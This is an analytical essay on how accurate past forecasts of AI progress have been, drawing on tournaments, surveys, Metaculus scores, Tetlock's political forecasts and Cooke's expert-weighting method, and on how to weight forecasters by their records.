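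Over all 38 questions, though, the groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The specialists' lead on AI didn't show up in the total partly because they did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

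Participants in both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but as individuals they did not beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". These rules do well on unlikely events that do not happen and quantities that change slowly, which many of the questions were about. But "nothing changes" would have predicted the AI benchmarks very badly, so a forecaster who did worse than that rule overall may still have been much more useful on AI.

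The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. This advantage was more than five times the largest gap between the groups, so taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy far more than picking the better group. Even the median did not beat trend extrapolation, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change.

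### What a correlation of zero can rule out

The organizers also checked whether people who did well on the near-term questions held different views about the risks by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This counts against any claim, from either side, that the best forecasters have already shown that side to be right about AI risk. With 169 people, a correlation of zero has a margin of error of about ±0.15, so a strong link would have been visible if the accuracy scores measured skill well.

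But 38 questions measure skill poorly. If only 30% of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting differences in skill and the rest is luck, the observed correlation would be the true one multiplied by √0.3, or about 0.55. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.27, which the organizers would probably have noticed, but one of 0.25 would appear as 0.14, which they could have missed. The participants were also unusually skilled, and a narrow range of skill makes any link harder to see.

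The result also does not show that near-term skill is useless for long-range questions. Skill could carry over perfectly and still have zero correlation with the estimated risk. This could happen if the true risk from AI were 3%, skilled forecasters all said between 2% and 4%, and unskilled ones were scattered from 0.1% to 30%, half of them too low and half too high. The skilled forecasters' estimates would then be closer together than everyone else's, so it would be worth comparing the spread of estimates as well as their middle.

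Most of the 38 questions had little to do with AI. Someone who scored well by expecting few nuclear weapons tests and slow progress in carbon capture has not shown much skill at forecasting AI. A correlation based only on the AI questions would be more relevant, but it would mostly reflect how people had judged one fast-moving technology.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, and the results will show whether the people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. The 2030 results will be a better test of lasting accuracy than the present ones, but they will cover a much shorter period than the forecasts for 2100.

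### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who follow AI closely did better over a single year. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and its posts on X. The sample was not typical, as half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Epoch AI reviewed their results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

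| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
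| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters overestimated progress in fixing software and greatly overestimated public concern, but they underestimated progress in hacking and expected only about half the actual revenue. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave them a starting figure that was several months old. Epoch AI calculated that people who had known the correct figure and expected revenue to triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

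The survey's respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Three related questions are too few to judge anyone by, but they show that people who forecast test scores well can be less accurate about the consequences.

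The most useful result for the long-range debate compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group forecast higher benchmark scores, but neither group was clearly more accurate. Their mean accuracy scores were −0.014 and +0.059, respectively, on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2. The 2025 results therefore give almost no indication of which group to trust about the 2030s. Even perfect benchmark forecasts would not have settled the disagreement, because some people expect human-level AI later on the grounds that benchmarks may not measure useful ability.

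Scores also depended on when people answered. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, in December 2024, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3's 24% on FrontierMath already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median after it was about 10 points too high. Someone who waited a few weeks could therefore outscore a more skilful forecaster who answered earlier, unless the scorer compared only forecasts made on the same day.

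In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, that AI experts had done better but their forecasts were still too slow, and that the leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. By his account, when company leaders expected an event in six months, readers would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months.

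Todd's own forecasts on LEAP, the expert panel he joined in August 2025, were also mixed. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. AI had scored 40% and 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. He forecast six hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October. Most of the panel forecast about three hours, which the Forecasting Research Institute found AI had reached by May. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of the leading companies was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high.

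Todd's ranking of the groups is plausible, but he did not choose the questions in advance or score every group on the same list. Company leaders make many public statements, and a reviewer may remember the ones that came true. AI progress also sped up during this period, so anyone who habitually expects fast progress would have done well. Todd says he often forecast a rate in early 2025 halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one. This was a reasonable way to handle his uncertainty, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

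The two comparisons also suggest that later and better-informed forecasts are not always more accurate. The median AI Digest respondent forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Several months later, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. The survey's self-selected enthusiasts did better on this question than a panel that included recognized experts, perhaps because they were right to trust the faster trend or because they usually expect fast progress.

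### What Metaculus gained from its best forecasters

Metaculus publishes the median forecast of its users, and for some years it published a second forecast that gave more weight to people with better records. After weighting, it moved the result closer to 0% or 100%, on the theory that crowd forecasts are usually too close to 50%. Comparing the two gives some direct evidence on whether weighting improves forecasts about AI.

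In 2023 Metaculus scored both forecasts on all its resolved AI questions, using the Brier score for yes/no questions and the CRPS for numerical ones. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Forecast | 64 yes/no questions | 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Median of users | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted by past accuracy | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Know-nothing baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The weighted forecast was 12% better on the yes/no questions and 7% worse on the numerical ones. Because Metaculus changed the weights and the boldness of the forecast together, nobody can tell from these figures how much each change helped or hurt. One of the researchers explained in a comment that users had been overconfident on some numerical questions, and that making the forecast bolder had increased the overconfidence. So the weights may have helped on both kinds of question.

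The users' score of 0.207 is only modestly better than 0.25, and a critic had described their performance as near chance. Metaculus replied that many of the questions were hard. In its simulations, users with perfectly calibrated probabilities would still have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. These points count against the claim that the users were guessing, but Metaculus was judging its own product. It also warned that a good record over all AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. The questions covered company funding, laws and hardware as well as what AI can do.

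That mixture matters because errors can differ by subject. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in several measures of research output, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. A single score for "AI" would hide this difference. Someone who wants to know how capable models will be should look mainly at the benchmark questions, even though that leaves a smaller sample.

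### Twenty-five years of political forecasts

None of these tournaments has lasted long enough to show whether people who are right after three years are still right after twenty. The best evidence comes from political forecasting. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and educated non-specialists to estimate the chance of various events within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

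The questions covered which countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers and which countries' borders would change. The researchers chose these events to give forecasters a fair chance, since both are rare and have causes that people can study in advance.

| Subject | Specialists' Brier score | Non-specialists' Brier score | Rise in Brier score per year of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
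| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons forecast clearly better than other people, but specialists in borders did not. The nuclear specialists' lead came mainly from telling apart the countries that would build weapons from those that would not, rather than just from giving lower probabilities to everything. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea in 2006.

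Tetlock and colleagues also found that accuracy seemed to decline more slowly over longer horizons among forecasters who did well over the first five years. This is the study's most encouraging result for AI because it suggests that an early lead can last. But part of the result comes from the question design. The forecasts were cumulative, so Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 counted as a success within 5, 10 and 25 years for anyone who had forecast them in 1997. To test whether a lead lasts, a scorer would have to exclude events from the first five years and judge forecasters only on the next twenty.

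The samples were also tiny, with 13 people in 1988 (4 of them nuclear specialists) and 34 in 1997 (11 of them specialists). Only three countries became declared nuclear powers. Participants had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Sceptics can fairly object that the period was calm and the questions were easy. The researchers reply that the specialists' advantage held even when they counted only the three countries that changed, but three is still a very small number of cases.

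The study also illustrates that, however much data we have, weighting forecasters by early accuracy matters little when their long-range forecasts are close. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average 11% chance of nuclear war within 25 years, and the non-specialists gave 18%. No such war happened, which slightly favours the specialists, with a likelihood ratio of 0.89 / 0.82, or 1.09. But for the full century to 2097 the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so it hardly matters which group we trust more. The same is true of some AI questions. The median AGI dates of LEAP's experts and superforecasters are only three years apart, so better weights could hardly change the combined date.

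### Turning scores into weights

When forecasters do disagree about the long run, a reader can use their records to decide how much each should count. The basic rule comes from probability theory:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the forecaster gave to what happened

The sign ∝ means that the reader must then rescale the weights to add up to 100%. With several independent outcomes, the reader multiplies by the probability of each one. The ratio of two forecasters' weights is therefore multiplied by the likelihood ratio between them, and a forecaster who gave 0% to an event that happened permanently loses all their weight.

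The rule is too harsh when several milestones depend on the same advance, because it counts one success many times. A simple correction is to raise the combined probability to the power m/n, where n is the number of milestones and m is the effective number of independent ones, given by the earlier formula. If the milestones are either all met or all missed, m is 1 and the whole list counts as one typical milestone.

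A second correction allows for a short record and for doubt about whether near-term accuracy carries over to the long run:

final weight = λ × weight from the record + (1 − λ) × equal weight

Setting λ to 1 weights forecasters entirely by their records, and setting it to 0 weights them all equally. No study yet shows what λ should be for AI forecasts over 15 or 20 years, so the reader has to choose a value, preferably before seeing the scores.

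For example, suppose three forecasters judged ten language milestones. Ann gave each milestone a 30% chance, Ben 50% and Carl 70%. Eight came true. A reader trusted all three forecasters equally before seeing the results. For human-level AI by 2040, Ann gives a 10% chance, Ben 40% and Carl 80%. The correlation between each pair of milestones is 0.5, so the ten count as about 1.8 independent ones. The reader sets λ at one half.

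| Weighting | Ann | Ben | Carl | Combined chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 43% |
| From the record, without shrinkage | 0.5% | 16% | 84% | 73% |
| Shrunk for correlation | 19% | 35% | 47% | 53% |
| Shrunk for correlation, then halfway to equal | 26% | 34% | 40% | 48% |

Without shrinkage, the combined forecast is almost entirely Carl's. After both corrections, Carl counts about one and a half times as much as Ann, and the combined forecast rises by only five percentage points. That seems right for a record that consists mostly of one correct judgement about language software.

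The same method can be tried on the four AI results from the 2022 tournament. Multiplying the ratios in the last column of that table gives 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, which translates to a weight of 98% for them. With a pairwise correlation of 0.5 between results, the ratio falls to 5.3 and the weight to 84%. If a single advance settled all four questions, the ratio is 2.8 and the weight is 74%. Moving the 84% weight halfway towards equal weights lowers it to 67%.

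However, weighting can't fully correct an error that both groups share. The specialists gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030 and the superforecasters gave 1%, so any weighted average must lie between those figures. If both groups consistently underestimate AI, the right answer may be above 9%. A reader could instead adjust everyone's forecasts upwards, but that assumes the groups will keep making the same mistake, and Todd says he had corrected his own by the end of 2025.

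### Cooke's test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a more formal way to weight experts in the 1980s. Researchers have since used it for volcanoes, food poisoning, melting ice sheets and nuclear safety. Before the real question, the experts answer about ten or more test questions from their own field. The organizers already know the answers to these or will soon learn them. For each test question, the experts give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

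Each expert then receives two scores. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were accurate would do at least as badly by chance. If five of ten true values fall outside someone's 90% ranges, this probability is well under 1%, and the expert gets almost no weight. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't earn a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the two scores combine into an overall score, which determines the weight, and they describe the method as fairly demanding.

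Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tested whether the weights help on new questions, using 49 studies with 530 experts. For every possible split of each study's test questions, the researchers set the weights on 80% and tried them on the other 20%. The weighted combination beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. It was slightly less well calibrated on the new questions, but its narrower ranges made up for this.

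Weighting improved single best guesses much less. Most people who combine experts' estimates average the middle estimates, and the typical error of that method was 1.65 times that of Cooke's best weighted version. It was also 1.46 times that of a version that weighted experts equally and combined their full ranges of uncertainty. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how unsure they were, and the weights reduced the error by a further factor of only about 1.13. In an American food safety study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 beef samples had contained salmonella. The true figure was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, while the combined distributions gave a median close to 200, and weighting changed that median little.

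Critics have asked whether an expert's score reflects lasting skill or just luck and tiredness on the day. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real people's answers. If the differences between experts were only noise, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, compared with the two or three studies expected by chance. The differences between experts are therefore real in most panels, although the researchers estimate that about a fifth of panels may have no meaningful differences.

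The weights can still be unstable when there are few test questions. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. When the researchers left out three questions at a time and set the weights using the other 13, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 (ignored) to 1 (the only expert counted). *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* reports a milder problem, in which the weighted forecast did worse on new questions but still better than an equally weighted one.

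These tests also compare accuracy only across similar questions. They show that experts who do well on some test questions tend to do well on others, but not that the same experts will do well on the question the study is about, which often has no answer yet. Accuracy probably carries over well from judging bacteria in beef to judging bacteria in chicken, but it carries over much less well from predicting next year's benchmark scores to predicting whether human-level AI will exist in 2040.

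Cooke's method would still improve AI surveys by adding questions that can be scored early. The best-known surveys sent a questionnaire to hundreds or thousands of researchers and gave every reply equal weight, which Cooke and colleagues advise against when the aim is to measure uncertainty. If the 2016 survey had included a dozen questions whose answers would be known by 2018, later readers could have checked whether the respondents who did well on those also gave more accurate dates for the rest.

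### Good records that may not last

A large field of forecasters will produce some excellent records by luck. If the 421 people in the AI Digest survey had all been equally skilful, the winner would still have finished about three standard deviations above the average by chance. The best safeguard is to check whether the 2025 leaders do well again in a second contest, which should be possible because AI Digest has run another survey for 2026. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, came third in 2025. Her result is a reason not to dismiss a forecaster for one old miss, though a single third place is also limited evidence of skill.

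The many reports that forecasters underestimated AI are less independent than they seem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores that were far too low on the MATH benchmark. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated MATH scores, and expert surveys from that period contained similar errors. These results mostly reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Four studies of that surprise measure its size more precisely, but they don't provide four separate reasons to trust the forecasters who expected it.

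A consistent bias toward fast or slow progress can also be mistaken for skill. In the invented example, Carl gave every milestone a 70% chance. He expected fast progress in general but showed no sign of knowing which milestones would come true. If progress had been slow, Ann would have had the best score with equally little knowledge. To detect this, a scorer can check whether a forecaster gave higher probabilities to the milestones that came true than to those that did not. Unlike Carl, the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study pass this check.

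A lean toward expecting fast progress can deserve some credit, because a forecaster may have good reasons for it. But it should count as one correct judgement, however many milestones it affects. It may also stop being correct. Someone who expected more change than others did in every field would have done well on AI benchmarks since 2022 and badly on hydrogen and carbon capture. Forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s depend partly on robots, factories and employers' willingness to change, and the same lean could make those forecasts less accurate.

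Superforecasters are the clearest case of forecasters whose record in one field did not carry over fully to another. They earned their status mainly on questions about world politics that resolved within about a year. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters in that programme were more intelligent, more open-minded and more knowledgeable about politics, and they spent longer thinking about and updating their forecasts. Open-mindedness and frequent updating should help with AI too, but knowledge of politics does not help predict how quickly a language model will learn mathematics. Superforecasters did worse than the specialists on the AI questions of 2022, although the two groups did equally well overall.

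AI systems now forecast ordinary questions as well as the best people, and they raise the same problem. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how their accuracy declines on less ordinary questions. Because AI systems can answer thousands of questions at many time horizons, researchers may be able to measure the decline much faster than they could with a few hundred people.

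Until such evidence exists, the most informative near-term questions are those on which people with different long-range views disagree. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some of whom gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while others gave it 0.12%. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Suppose the worried group gives one such event a 50% chance and the sceptics give it 25%. If it happens, someone who had trusted the groups equally should give the worried group two-thirds of the weight, which raises the combined risk from 10% to 13%. If both groups had given the event the same chance, it would be no reason to favour either, however accurate they both were.
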